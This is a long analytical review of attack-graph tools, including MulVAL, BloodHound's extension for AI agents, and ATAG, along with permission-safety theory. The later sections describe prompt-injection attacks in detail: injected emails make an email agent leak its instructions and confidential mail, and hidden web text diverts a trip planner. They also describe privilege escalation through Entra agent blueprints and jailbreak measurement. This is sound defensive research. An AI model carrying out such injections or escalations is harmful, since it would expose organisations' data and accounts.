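Sommestad and Sandström (2015), in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, compared MulVAL's predictions with the results of a live exercise. They knew of no earlier test of an attack graph tool against observed attacks.

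The exercise took place in November 2012 on more than a thousand virtual machines, including 199 targets that belonged to eight fictitious organisations. Some organisations had only a few computers, while others had several zones with firewalls between them. The machines ran various versions of Windows and Linux with common office and server software. Scripts simulated employees, following patterns of browsing, email and file use recorded from 17 people at three real organisations. Unlike most real employees, the scripts clicked every link and opened every attachment.

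Two teams attacked the networks for 48 hours, without a scheduled break, to find hidden secret keys. One team was made up of researchers from the Swedish Defence Research Agency, and the other of security specialists from the Swedish Armed Forces. They used only public tools and publicly known exploits. The teams logged 134 attempts to break in and gained full administrative control of 40 machines.

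Sommestad and Sandström gave MulVAL a network model that was unusually accurate in most respects. They took the layout and accounts from the files that had created the networks, and the permitted connections from the firewalls' settings. Only the list of software flaws depended on a scanner, the commercial product Nexpose. They also labelled the scripted employees "incompetent", MulVAL's term for users whom an attacker can trick. The resulting graph contained 495,360 attack paths of up to 60 steps.

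| MulVAL's prediction | Machines | Taken over | Not taken over | Share taken over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker can gain full control | 80 | 6 | 74 | 8% |
| An attacker cannot gain full control | 119 | 34 | 85 | 29% |

MulVAL predicted that 80 of the 199 machines were vulnerable, but six of those were among the 40 that were compromised. A random selection of 80 machines would have included about 16. Machines that MulVAL had predicted to be safe were more than three times as likely to be compromised as those it had predicted to be vulnerable.

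### Bad input and bad rules

The attackers compromised 34 machines that MulVAL had predicted to be safe, always through flaws that Nexpose hadn't reported. They used one Windows flaw, known since 2008, to compromise 24 machines. Sommestad and Sandström had expected the scanner to miss some flaws, because an earlier study had found that scanners detect only about half of the flaws in a network. That study also suggested that Nessus, the scanner MulVAL's makers recommend, would have done no better.

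Bad input only partly explained MulVAL's errors. When Sommestad and Sandström added the missing flaws by hand, MulVAL correctly predicted only seven more of the 34 machines. It still ruled out full control of the other 27, because under its rules, exploiting a flaw from another machine gives an attacker only some user's privileges, and full control requires a further step. The flaws in this exercise gave full control immediately. Even for the 13 machines that MulVAL now predicted correctly, its attack path included an extra step that the attackers didn't need.

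After the researchers manually added the missing flaws and corrected the privileges, MulVAL predicted all 40 compromises, according to the paper's results section (its conclusion says all but one). They could also catch all 40 by adding the missing flaws and counting every machine where an attacker could run code with any privileges. But this flagged the vast majority of the surviving machines too, so the warnings would be of little use to an administrator.

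MulVAL assumes that attackers never lose a privilege, which tends to add paths that nobody could follow. Its assumption about remote flaws made it miss paths that attackers used, which is worse for a defender. Sommestad and Sandström point out that a tool designed for the worst case would have assumed full control.

A model of an AI agent's permissions could go wrong in the same two ways. It might omit one of the agent's credentials, or a rule might treat a reporting tool as read-only when the tool can run any database command. The missing credential is probably the easier problem, because many systems keep records of accounts and permissions that a program can read directly. A scanner, by contrast, has to detect flaws from their symptoms. Even a complete list of permissions wouldn't correct a rule that understates what one of them allows.

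Of the 74 machines that MulVAL flagged but the attackers didn't take, the attackers tried to get into some and failed, and scanned others without finding an attack worth trying. They rarely tried a reliable exploit from one of MulVAL's paths, and more often guessed passwords, emailed malware or attacked web applications. A different team, or the same team with more time, might have taken some of the 74, so the 8% success rate is weaker evidence about MulVAL's accuracy than the 34 misses are.

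### How far the result extends

The result comes from one exercise with one tool and one scanner. Sommestad and Sandström think it should apply to similar programs such as NetSPA, which share many of MulVAL's assumptions. That seems plausible for the scanner's omissions, but less so for the mistake about privileges, which another program might not make.

The networks were also more vulnerable than a normal company's, and some of the machines hadn't been updated for a decade. The researchers thought this should have helped MulVAL, because old flaws are well documented. The networks lacked the custom-built applications and large business systems that real companies have. The attackers were competent professionals, not criminals or disgruntled employees, and they didn't choose their targets at random. People who look for known flaws should favour the machines that MulVAL flagged, which makes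 its poor performance more surprising.

The attackers kept their own logs, but screen recordings of about half of them revealed no errors that would change the result. A fairer objection is that the exercise mainly tested the scanner Nexpose. Sommestad and Sandström reply that researchers have promoted attack graphs because they can run on scanner results with little manual work. They still recommend interpreting the result cautiously and testing other combinations of tools. In the meantime, they advise people to lower their expectations of how well attack graphs predict attacks.

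### Later tests

Later work hasn't overturned this result, mainly because researchers have hardly repeated the test. *A Quantitative Framework for the Validation of Twin-Based Cyber Defense* (Baiardi and Sammartino, 2025) proposes a way to continuously validate defences on models of a system, and notes the lack of realistic data on intrusions that use new attack strategies. *The MAL Simulator* (Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues, September 2026) describes a new simulator from KTH, where several of MAL's creators work. Nyberg and colleagues did not evaluate how well it predicts events on a real network, and wrote that such an evaluation still had little precedent.

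One obstacle to comparing simulated attacks with real ones is that the same attacker would have to operate in both the simulator and the real network. The KTH team modelled a network of 37 virtual machines in a *cyber range*, a facility for practising attacks and defences. An automated attacker called Lore already works on that network, but its behaviour would be difficult to reproduce in the simulator. The team's inventory data also didn't show which machines had software flaws, so they gave every machine in the model one. This avoids the problem of identifying the flaws, which Nexpose failed to solve.

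Even within the simulator, the results depended heavily on the attacker. The team trained software defenders against attackers that explored the network at random or in a fixed order. These defenders did significantly worse against an attacker that had learned from experience, because it moved faster and favoured a route that set off fewer alarms.

Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, moved the defenders from the simulator to the 37-machine network. (Teodor Sommestad also led the 2015 test.) In 134 two-hour episodes, Lore attacked while a defender could shut machines down or cut them off from other parts of the network. Each defender received penalty points for every machine Lore took over and every service the defender itself disrupted. The best defender, which had trained in the simulator with false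 alarms, had a lower average penalty than a simple rule that reacted to every alarm. Training in even a crude simulation can therefore be useful on a real network.

The two 2026 papers also give a rough idea of what the simulator got wrong. In simulated tests with false alarms, doing nothing was the worst policy, with an average penalty of about 81,000 points, compared with about 62,000 for the simple rule. On the actual network, doing nothing had a lower penalty than the simple rule in all four combinations of attacker and user activity. When Lore headed for one particular machine and simulated employees were at work, the penalty was about 2,900 points for doing nothing and about 9,500 for the simple rule. The comparison is loose because the simulated attackers differed from Lore and tried to take everything they could reach. But a company that relied on the simulator alone would have installed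 the simple rule and been worse off than if it had done nothing.

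## How BloodHound maps chains of permissions, now including AI agents

MulVAL's errors in the Swedish exercise came partly from an incomplete list of software flaws and partly from a rule that understated what an attacker could gain from some flaws. But an attack path can also consist entirely of permissions that administrators granted on purpose, which a program can read from the company's own records. BloodHound, which the security company SpecterOps maintains, finds such paths by searching a graph of accounts and permissions. Since July 2026, its paid version has also covered AI agents on Microsoft's platforms.

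### Attack paths without a software flaw

Active Directory, Microsoft's standard system for managing accounts on Windows networks, groups accounts and machines into *domains*. SpecterOps' *Attack Graph Model Design Requirements and Examples* (2025) describes a two-step path to control of a domain, in which a user belongs to a group and the group has full control of the domain. Anyone who steals that user's password can take over the domain, even though every setting works as intended.

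Other paths are longer and harder to spot. Suppose, to extend an example in SpecterOps' *Traversable Edges*, that an attacker has the password of Alice, who works on a company's service desk:

1. Alice belongs to the Service Desk group.
2. The Service Desk group may reset Bob's password.
3. Bob is an administrator of a shared computer.
4. A domain administrator is signed in to that computer.

The attacker can reset Bob's password, sign in as Bob, take control of the computer and steal the domain administrator's credentials from it. The company probably has a good reason for each of the three permissions, and the domain administrator is only using the computer. A vulnerability scanner would find nothing wrong, and no patch would close the path.

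According to *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026), Dunagan, Zheng and Simon described such chains in 2009 as an "identity snowball attack". Each account can give the attacker access to more machines, which may hold the credentials of more accounts.

Cloud systems have the same problem. Kohler (2026), in *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier*, describes an automated account in a company's development environment. It can't administer the production systems, but it can modify a program that runs under a more powerful role. That role can assume a deployment role in another account, and the deployment role can reach production. A search of the company's policies for one that gives the development environment access to production would find nothing.

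### How BloodHound finds the paths

BloodHound gets its data from *collectors*, programs that query a directory for its users, groups, computers and permissions, and for who is signed in where. According to Wiz's *BloodHound Community Edition Tutorial*, a collector saves the results to files, and a database turns them into a graph. Each node is an account, group, machine or similar item, and each arrow is a relationship such as "belongs to" or "may reset the password of".

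An arrow counts as an attack step if whoever controls the first node can take enough control of the second to use its outgoing arrows. Some rights allow this only in combination. For example, two rights to request changes from a domain are harmless alone, but an account with both can copy the domain's password data. BloodHound looks for such combinations before it searches for paths, and adds a single arrow for each one it finds.

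In MulVAL, this would be a rule with two conditions. BloodHound has already applied such rules before the search, so an attacker can follow each arrow without meeting any other condition, and finding an attack path is like finding a route on a map. The search time grows only in proportion to the number of nodes and arrows. But a simple route can't represent a step that needs two separate accounts, such as a payment that one employee has to request and another has to approve.

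The usual target is Domain Admin, the most powerful account in a domain. BloodHound searches for the path with the fewest steps, because each extra step is another chance to fail or set off an alarm. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs*, a 2022 paper on choosing which relationships to remove, notes that before BloodHound made their work easier, attackers relied on experience and rules of thumb, and reached Domain Admin partly by luck. SpecterOps' *BloodHound Community Edition*, the documentation for the free version, recommends the program to both attackers and defenders.

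Defenders want to remove *choke points*, SpecterOps's term for arrows that many paths depend on. This is harder than finding a path. Some arrows have to stay because people need them for their work. It is also NP-hard to choose a limited number of arrows to remove so that the attacker's shortest path becomes as long as possible, which means nobody knows a method that is always fast.

The graph is a snapshot and can go out of date. The domain administrator in the example, for instance, might sign out an hour after the collector runs. SpecterOps therefore labels each arrow with the date BloodHound last detected it.

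### Why no general procedure can decide whether a right can leak

People can often use their permissions to change other permissions. For example, the owner of a file can share it, and an administrator can create an account and give it access. A company might want to know whether any sequence of permitted changes could give someone a right they should not have. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no general procedure can answer this question.

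They represent permissions as a table. Each row is a *subject*, such as a user or a running program, and each column is an *object*, such as a file. Subjects also count as objects. In one of their examples, Sam creates two files, Code and Data, and then lets Joe run the first and read the second:

| | Sam | Joe | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam | | | own | own |
| Joe | | | execute | read |

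The table changes only through *commands*. A command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights. If they do, it adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. A starting table is *safe* for a right if no sequence of commands can put that right in a cell that lacked it. Harrison and colleagues point out that such a leak isn't necessarily bad, because owners share files deliberately.

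One of their commands closely resembles the case of the assistant that reads a salary spreadsheet for an employee. If one subject can read a file, and another has the right to read indirectly through that subject, the command gives the second subject the right to read the file and then immediately removes that right. The table ends up unchanged, but the command still counts as a leak because in a real system the second subject could have read the file in between.

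The proof uses the *Turing machine*, a theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to fixed rules. It can carry out any computation, and no procedure can tell for every Turing machine whether it will ever reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues show how to build a permission system that imitates any Turing machine:

- Each cell of the tape is a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
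- The symbol in a cell is a right that the subject has over itself.
- The machine's current state is another such right. It belongs to the subject for the cell that the machine is reading.
- Each move of the machine is a command that deletes some rights and adds others. If the machine needs more tape, the command creates a new subject.

The right that stands for the final state can appear in the table only if the machine reaches that state. A procedure that could decide safety for every permission system could therefore decide whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which is impossible.

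One can still prove that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues give a procedure for deciding safety when each command performs only one operation, though they admit such systems are unrealistic. The question is also decidable if no command can create anything, but answering it may take impractically long.

Many researchers had concluded from the 1976 paper's main result that safety is undecidable whenever owners control access to their own files. In *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, Li and Tripunitara (2005) disproved this for a well-known scheme of that kind by giving a procedure that decides safety in time that grows with the cube of the input's size. They later found two errors in the 1976 paper, described in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, but neither affects the main result.

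Li and Tripunitara also point out that an untrusted subject might use a trusted one as an intermediary. This corrects Harrison and colleagues' suggestion to delete trusted subjects from the table before checking for leaks, on the grounds that those subjects won't misuse their rights. A company would make the same mistake if it left its own AI agent out of the analysis because it trusted the agent.

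### The take-grant model

The question is much easier in the *take-grant model*, which Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in the same year, according to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*. The model is a graph whose arrows carry rights, including two special ones called "take" and "grant". Bishop (1988), in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, gives the four rules for changing the graph:

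- A subject with the take right over a node can take any right that node has.
- A subject with the grant right over a node can give it any right the subject has.
- A subject can create a new node and have any rights over it.
- A subject can give up its own rights.

A program can decide whether one node could ever acquire a given right over another, and the time this takes is proportional to the size of the graph. It doesn't need to try sequences of changes, because two cooperating subjects can pass rights in either direction along a take or grant arrow between them. All the subjects in a cluster joined by such arrows can therefore share their rights, so the program only has to find the clusters and check for certain kinds of path between them.

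Bishop also gives rules for how information can move without any transfer of rights. If a subject can read one node and write to another, it can pass information from the first to the second. For example, an assistant that can read the salary spreadsheet and send messages to an employee can pass on its contents, even though the employee never acquires the right to open the file. Bishop assumes that any information that can move this way has moved, the same kind of worst-case assumption that MulVAL and NetSPA make.

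The model is fast because it has only four ways to change rights, but someone has to translate a real company's rules into those four. *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, a doctoral thesis, concluded that the model, with some extensions, can find weaknesses in existing systems.

To give quick and complete answers, permission analysis therefore has to restrict what its model can express. MulVAL assumes that attackers never lose a privilege and works with a fixed set of machines, so it eventually runs out of new conclusions. The first assumption isn't enough by itself. Bishop reports a later proof by Harrison and Ruzzo that safety remains undecidable even if nobody can delete anything.

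BloodHound also searches a fixed set of nodes. It accounts for many possible changes by treating the right to make a change as an attack step. For example, an attacker who is allowed to add members to a group can join it, so BloodHound draws an arrow to the group. But its results are complete only for the nodes and relationships in the graph.

### Agents that act as someone else

SpecterOps (2026) announced the extension for AI agents on 28 July as part of BloodHound Enterprise, its paid product. Kohler, the company's chief product officer, described the extension as a preview. *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (Shamir, 2026) gives the fullest account. Shamir leads research and development at SpecterOps, so this is a seller's description of its own product.

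The extension covers Copilot Studio, parts of the developer platform Azure AI Foundry, and Power Automate, which runs automated sequences of actions called *flows*. It also covers Entra Agent ID, which gives agents accounts in Microsoft's cloud directory, Entra. Its collector has read-only access and does not read passwords or keys.

The main addition is an "acts as" arrow from an agent to the identity it uses. Without it, a graph could show that an employee may use an agent and that the agent's maker may open a database, but not that the employee could reach the database through the agent. This matters for Copilot Studio agents that use their makers' credentials. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls an agent's direct use of a person's credentials impersonation, because the records then don't show whether the agent or the person was responsible for an action.

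Someone who can edit such an agent may be more dangerous than someone who can only use it. Shamir points out that a co-author can change the agent's instructions or tools while the agent continues to use the maker's credentials, so the co-author can influence what the agent does with the maker's authority.

A public agent might let people use it without signing in. If it also uses its maker's credentials, an anonymous visitor can reach resources that normally require an account. Neither setting is necessarily a mistake. A company may want strangers to use its customer-service agent, and the agent may need a credential to look up opening hours. Shamir notes that different teams may review the two settings in different places, and each may find the setting it reviews acceptable.

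Flows can hide the user's identity even further. An agent may start a flow that starts a second flow, which uses a stored account to sign in to a database. The database checks that account's permissions and may never receive the name of the employee who made the request, so it can't block an employee who lacks access.

### The path from an employee to an Azure resource

Shamir works through an example in Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. A low-privileged employee has no access to a sensitive Azure resource, but can reach it in three steps:

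| Step | Relationship | Why the company allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Employee to agent | The employee may use the agent | The agent is there for employees to use |
| Agent to maker | The agent acts as its maker | The maker set up the connection deliberately |
| Maker to Azure resource | The maker has access to the resource | The maker needs it for work |

The employee's effective permissions therefore include the resource, or at least whatever part of it the agent's tools can use.

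Removing any of the three relationships closes the path, but taking the agent away from employees would defeat its purpose, and the maker may need the access. That leaves the middle relationship, which the company can remove by requiring the agent to use each employee's own credentials. This is disruptive because, according to Microsoft, the change takes effect at once for every agent in the affected environment, and each user also has to sign in for the connections that an agent's flows use.

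Maester offers an automated check that lists agents using their makers' credentials, so a company doesn't need a graph to find them. The graph also shows what each agent gives access to. If a company has 200 such agents and only three have makers with access to payroll, the graph can show administrators which three.

But the employee may be able to do less than the path suggests. Shamir's example doesn't specify the agent's tools. If the only tool that uses the maker's credentials reads a calendar, the employee can't use it to delete a database, even if the maker could. The agent may also refuse or misunderstand a request. The path is an upper limit on what the employee can reach through the maker's account, so an administrator still has to inspect the agent's tools. The path also doesn't show what an agent can do by combining several permitted tool calls, which researchers study separately.

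### Blueprints that control many agents

In Entra Agent ID, each agent identity belongs to a *blueprint*, a template that holds the credential for every agent made from it. Agents have no credentials of their own. KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID* (2026) reports that Copilot Studio now creates an Entra identity for every new agent, and that companies can't opt out.

SpecterOps draws arrows from each blueprint to its agents, and from the agents to whatever they can access. Researchers at other companies had already described the same weakness. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) explains that anyone who can add a credential to a blueprint can act as all its agents. A blueprint can have up to 250 agent identities in each company's directory, while an ordinary application has one. If four companies use the same blueprint, one stolen credential could expose up to 1,000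 identities. Red Canary also warns that an attacker who takes over a blueprint owner's account can act as the blueprint's agents, whatever other roles the owner has.

Agents can also inherit permissions that don't appear on their own records. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) reports that to find them, an administrator has to check both the blueprint, which determines what agents may inherit, and the blueprint's local account in the company's directory, which holds the permissions.

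Microsoft blocks some powerful permissions for agents, but Compass Security found that the restrictions are far from complete. Its researcher tried to assign 1,041 permissions to an agent, and Microsoft's system accepted 944 of them. Compass Security considers six of those dangerous. One of the six allows much the same changes to applications as a permission that Microsoft blocks.

In a demonstration, the owner of a blueprint used an agent's permission to assign roles and became Global Administrator, a role Microsoft does not allow agents to hold. This required no software flaw, because the owner was allowed to add credentials to the blueprint and the agent was allowed to assign roles.

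The 1976 question is so hard because new entities can be created, and blueprints also raise this problem. Compass Security found that a blueprint's local account can always create new agents, even when Microsoft's administration page doesn't show that permission. Bertram (2026), in *Entra Agent IDs*, adds that administrators can't revoke the permission, although Microsoft limits each such account to 250 new agents. An attacker might use an agent that didn't exist when BloodHound collected its data. The limit keeps the number of possibilities finite, but a graph of only existing agents could still miss some of what the blueprint can reach.

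When a company uses another firm's blueprint, the credential stays with that firm, the publisher. Datadog Security Labs demonstrated that an attacker who compromises the publisher's directory can act as agents in the customer's. The customer can map what those agents may do, but its own directory doesn't show who can add a credential at the publisher. In November, Proofpoint's *BluePhishing* (2026) described how attackers can get into a company through its consent to a third-party blueprint. eSecurity Planet's *BluePhishing* (2026) warns that one such approval could give attackers access to a company's Microsoft cloud.

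This research is good evidence that blueprints create real attack paths, although Datadog also sells security products. It doesn't test how accurately BloodHound maps a company's agents. A map can also go wrong when the platform doesn't work as its documentation implies. Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* describes a role for managing agents that also let its holders take over accounts unrelated to agents. Before Microsoft fixed this, a graph based on the role's stated purpose would have missed every path through those accounts, much as MulVAL missed machines because of its rule about remote flaws.

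Such rules can also go out of date. In October, *Microsoft Entra Agent ID Blueprint Registration To Prevent Unauthorized Agent Creation* (Nair, 2026) reported that Microsoft was changing its defaults for blueprint registration and agent permissions.

### Relationships that the extension leaves out

BloodHound draws an "acts as" arrow only after confirming that an agent uses an identity other than the current user's. Shamir explains that Microsoft's systems don't expose every relevant setting in a form that a program can reliably read. SpecterOps omits a relationship until it can collect and validate the data, and doesn't try to infer it. The omissions include:

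- who else may use a stored connection to another service
- the access that a connection gives to an identity
- who may run a flow without being able to edit it
- several relationships in Azure AI Foundry, including those for the agents themselves.

These gaps affect some of the paths that Shamir uses to promote the product. The extension shows which flows an agent starts and which connections those flows use. But if it has no arrow from a connection to the identity behind it, a path through a flow apparently stops at the connection, before reaching the account whose permissions matter. An intern who can run a payroll flow without going through an agent may not appear on any path.

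The extension does not list relationships for tool servers either, although Shamir mentions them as a risk. Many agents get their tools from servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. *AI Identity* (2026) warns that once an agent has signed in to such a server, it can use every tool there without a further check. An administrator who meant to approve one tool may therefore have given the agent access to all of them.

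It is reasonable for SpecterOps to leave out relationships it can't confirm, because administrators have to investigate every path and may stop taking the graph seriously if many are false. But in the Swedish exercise, the machines that MulVAL missed were a more serious failure than its false warnings, and omitting uncertain relationships makes such misses more likely. MulVAL and NetSPA mostly do the opposite and assume the worst when they lack information.

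The choice makes a path in BloodHound more informative than the absence of one. A path gives an administrator something specific to check and repair. If BloodHound shows no path, the employee may have no route to the resource, or the route may depend on a relationship that the extension doesn't collect. For a company that builds its agents in Foundry, the absence of a path is currently very weak evidence that no route exists.

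An attacker without permission to use the agent may still be able to exploit its access through prompt injection, for example by emailing a company whose agent reads incoming mail. Shamir's list of modelled relationships does not include one for people who can put text where an agent will read it. BloodHound could still show what the agent can reach, but the path would not start with the attacker.

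## ATAG applies a network attack-graph tool to AI-agent applications

*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, June 2025) covers the attacks through planted text that BloodHound's extension leaves out. It adds facts and rules about agents to MulVAL, which then derives attack paths through applications where several agents pass work to one another.

ATAG has four modules. The Agent Modeler describes the application, and the Vulnerability Mapper lists attacks known to work on its language models. The Attack Graph Generator then runs MulVAL on both sets of facts, and the Attack Graph Analyzer scores the agents and attack paths.

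### Agents in place of machines

The Agent Modeler starts from a description of the application and turns it into facts. Most of them have a rough counterpart in a network model:

| Network model in MulVAL | Application model in ATAG |
|---|---|
| Machine | Agent |
| Permitted connection | Message channel between two agents, such as shared memory |
| Connection to the internet | An agent's exchange with an outside service, such as a website or mail server |
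| Program running on the machine | Language model underlying the agent |
| Known flaw in the program | Attack known to work on that language model |
| No direct counterpart | Tool available to the agent |
| No direct counterpart | Missing safeguard, such as a check on incoming text |

ATAG assigns each flaw to a language model and uses a separate fact to record which agents use that model, so ten agents built on one model share all its flaws. It assigns a missing safeguard to an individual agent.

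ATAG represents permissions much less fully. It has no facts for identities or credentials. It does have a fact for an agent's tools, but none of the published rules use it and neither case study includes it. An agent that can only read a calendar and one that can approve payments would look the same in the graph unless they exchanged data with different outside services. Dehghantanha, by contrast, lists over-broad access tokens as a typical precondition for attacks that spread through cloud services.

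### A database of attacks on language models

MulVAL gets its information about software flaws from a public database. Gandhi and colleagues found no similar database of which attacks work on which versions of a language model, so they started one, the LLM vulnerability database (LVD). Each record names an attack, a model version and a technique. It also gives the tools the model had, whether it could read or write with them, the kind of harm, the severity and, where available, the attack success rate.

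At publication, the LVD had 44 records covering 37 model versions. The records came from three papers and from attacks that Gandhi and colleagues carried out. One record describes an attack on a version of Llama 3 that uses a single malicious document in the collection the model searches and succeeds 64% of the time. Another describes an attack that makes GPT-4o-mini reveal its instructions. Gandhi and colleagues tested this attack on their email application but give no success rate.

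The database has only 44 records spread over 37 versions, so at most three versions can have three or more records. The attack path in the first case study needs three different attacks on the same model, so ATAG could not derive it for most of the models in its database.

The Vulnerability Mapper also drops the tools and their permissions when it turns a record into a fact, keeping only the model, attack, technique, harm and severity. An attack demonstrated on a model with write access therefore counts equally against an agent that can only read.

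### The trip planner

The first case study is a travel application with three agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini. One extracts the destination, dates and interests from the user's request, another researches the destination on the web, and the third writes the itinerary. In the attack, someone adds a recommendation for a particular website to the user's request. Hidden text on that site promotes a place the attacker chose. The place then appears on the itinerary, which could send the traveller somewhere dangerous.

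MulVAL derives the attack in three steps:

1. The city-selection agent is vulnerable to prompt injection, because it takes the user's input, doesn't check it, and runs on a model with a recorded weakness to malicious links.
2. The travel-research agent is vulnerable to "excessive agency", meaning that it can be led to do more than its task requires, because it receives the first agent's output, can contact the internet, and runs on a model with a second recorded weakness.
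3. The itinerary agent is vulnerable to misinformation, because it receives the research, writes the final answer, and runs on a model with a third recorded weakness.

Each step depends on the one before, so an administrator could close the path in the graph by adding an input check to the city-selection agent. The real application might still be open to attack, because the travel-research agent browses the web and an attacker might get a malicious page into its search results without altering the user's request. MulVAL would not find this shorter route, because the rule for step 2 applies only if the previous agent is vulnerable to prompt injection.

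The published rules also leave out the attacker. MulVAL's original rules start from an attacker's position, such as a machine on the internet, and derive what the attacker could gain from there. ATAG's rules derive only that an agent is "vulnerable to" something. The graph therefore doesn't show who could have altered the traveller's request, or how.

### The email responder

The second application answers important emails automatically. An orchestrator passes tasks to four other agents, which fetch the mail, sort it into categories, rank it by urgency, and draft and send replies.

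The attacker only needs to send emails. The first gets the categoriser to include its own instructions in its output, which the drafter sends back in a reply. The attacker uses what the reply reveals to write another email, which gets the drafter to search the mailbox for confidential messages and reply with extracts. The drafter is a confused deputy because it uses its own permissions to search the mailbox and send mail on the attacker's behalf.

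The attack path in the graph starts with prompt injection of the orchestrator. The fetcher then retrieves the malicious mail. In the next two steps, the categoriser gives in to pressure and sorts the mail wrongly. Finally, the drafter leaks the instructions and then the data.

The published list of facts for this case omits the categoriser's language model, which the rules for both of the categoriser's steps require. From those facts alone, MulVAL would find no path to the data leak. The published graph does contain the path, so the omission is probably a slip in the paper, but it shows how one missing fact can make an application look safe.

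### How ATAG scores agents and paths

The Attack Graph Analyzer gives each agent a risk score:

agent's risk = number of interactions with other agents × attack success rate

The score uses an agent's number of interactions as a proxy for the harm an attacker could do through it, which is a poor substitute for the agent's permissions. In the published model of the email responder, the orchestrator and the categoriser each have four interactions, while the drafter has three. All the agents run on the same language model, so the drafter would get a lower score than the other two, even though it is the agent that sends the confidential data out.

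To score an attack path, the program works through the graph one rule at a time, multiplying the scores of everything the rule depends on by a score for the rule itself. If several rules lead to the same conclusion, the program uses the highest rule score. Gandhi and colleagues don't explain where the rule scores come from.

Suppose every attack succeeds half the time and every rule has a score of 1. The trip planner's three steps give 0.5³ = 0.125, which is reasonable if the steps are independent. The email responder's path has six steps, so its score should be 0.5⁶, or about 0.016. But the rule for the data leak depends on the orchestrator's prompt injection both directly and through other steps whose scores already include it. The formula ends up counting the prompt injection four times and the malicious mail twice:

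0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

This is one-sixteenth of the correct figure. Careless multiplication makes the attack look too unlikely, and an administrator who investigated the highest scores first might never get to it. Homer and colleagues had warned about the opposite error in network graphs, where careless multiplication across shared steps made an attack look too likely.

Gandhi and colleagues report no scores for either case study. They could not have calculated one for the email responder from the database alone, because its record of the attack that reveals an agent's instructions includes no success rate.

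ATAG also treats safeguards crudely, as either present or missing. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, model a hospital assistant in which a defence can make an attack step harder without ruling it out. They score each step with CVSS, using their own assumptions when an attack on a language model has no published rating. Their method is meant for early design, when nobody yet has the detailed configuration that MulVAL needs.

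### Rules written for the attacks they recover

Gandhi and colleagues conclude that ATAG "successfully captured all demonstrated vulnerabilities and attack paths" and that this validates its accuracy. But they designed the attacks themselves and wrote a set of rules for each one, so MulVAL was almost certain to derive the same attacks. The result confirmed that the rules and facts were consistent with each other.

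The rules follow the two attacks closely. For example, the rule for the data leak requires the drafter to have leaked its instructions first, because the attacker in the case study used them to write the second email. Another attacker might guess the instructions well enough to skip that stage. If the company stopped the instructions from leaking, the graph would no longer show the data leak, but someone could still send the second email.

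Unlike MulVAL's original rules, ATAG's refer to particular attacks, so adding a new kind of attack to the database has no effect until someone writes a rule that refers to it. Google Cloud's criticism that rule-based products find only known combinations therefore applies more to ATAG than to MulVAL.

The case studies show that MulVAL's engine can analyze agents, and that an attack through several agents can be written as a chain of preconditions and results. The attacks also show that GPT-4o-mini could be diverted this way in a working application, though Gandhi and colleagues don't report how many attempts they needed.

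They don't show how many real attack paths ATAG would miss, or how many false ones it would report, in an application its makers had never seen. Measuring this would take an exercise like Sommestad and Sandström's, with separate attackers and predictions from rules that nobody had adjusted to the attacks. Both applications are also small, and Gandhi and colleagues leave larger ones to future work.

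### Susceptibility as a fixed fact

Once the database has a record of an attack on a language model, MulVAL treats the attack as certain to work, but language models are less consistent. Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, reworded each test prompt 25 times for models in the GPT-4 series and concluded that refusal is probabilistic rather than fixed. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that even with identical prompts, models switched between refusing and complying at an average rate of 7.8% with the randomness setting at zero and 19.4% at 1.0.

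For a worst-case analysis, this matters less than it might seem, because an attacker can often try again. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack that works 1% of the time. The chance that it works at least once in 90 attempts is about 60%. It is therefore sensible to treat an attack that sometimes works as one that will work.

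Treating a model without a record as safe is much less sensible. Every published ATAG rule requires a recorded weakness in the agent's language model. If a company moved its agents from GPT-4o-mini to a new model that nobody had added to the database, every attack path would vanish from the graph. A provider can also change a model's behaviour without changing its name, and the old records would then remain in use even if they were no longer true. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) makes the related point that version numbers cannot fully describe how a model behaves.

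The success rates raise a different problem, because ATAG multiplies figures that different researchers measured in different ways. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if they are meant to measure comparable things and the tests actually measure them. The choice of judge alone can change the rate substantially. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Their attack had a 96.0% success rate when they counted every answer without a standard refusal phrase, but 2.7% when another language model judged the content. Many of the answers had only translated the request back into English.

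An attack success rate measured on a language model alone may not apply to an agent built on it. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports a large loss of safety when models are placed inside an agent's software. The rate can also vary with the task. In *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026), GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 had the same average attack success rate, 13.3%, in one setting. In another, with an expenses agent, the rate was 33.3% for GPT-5.4 and 11.1% for GLM-5. The LVD identifies each record by attack, model version and technique, so it can't store separate rates for different settings.

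Success rates can still be useful. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) repeated 60 test cases three times on one agent, and the overall rate stayed fairly stable. A rate from repeated tests of the same agent on similar tasks would be a reasonable input for a graph, but most entries in ATAG's database are not rates of this kind.

### Application models from source code

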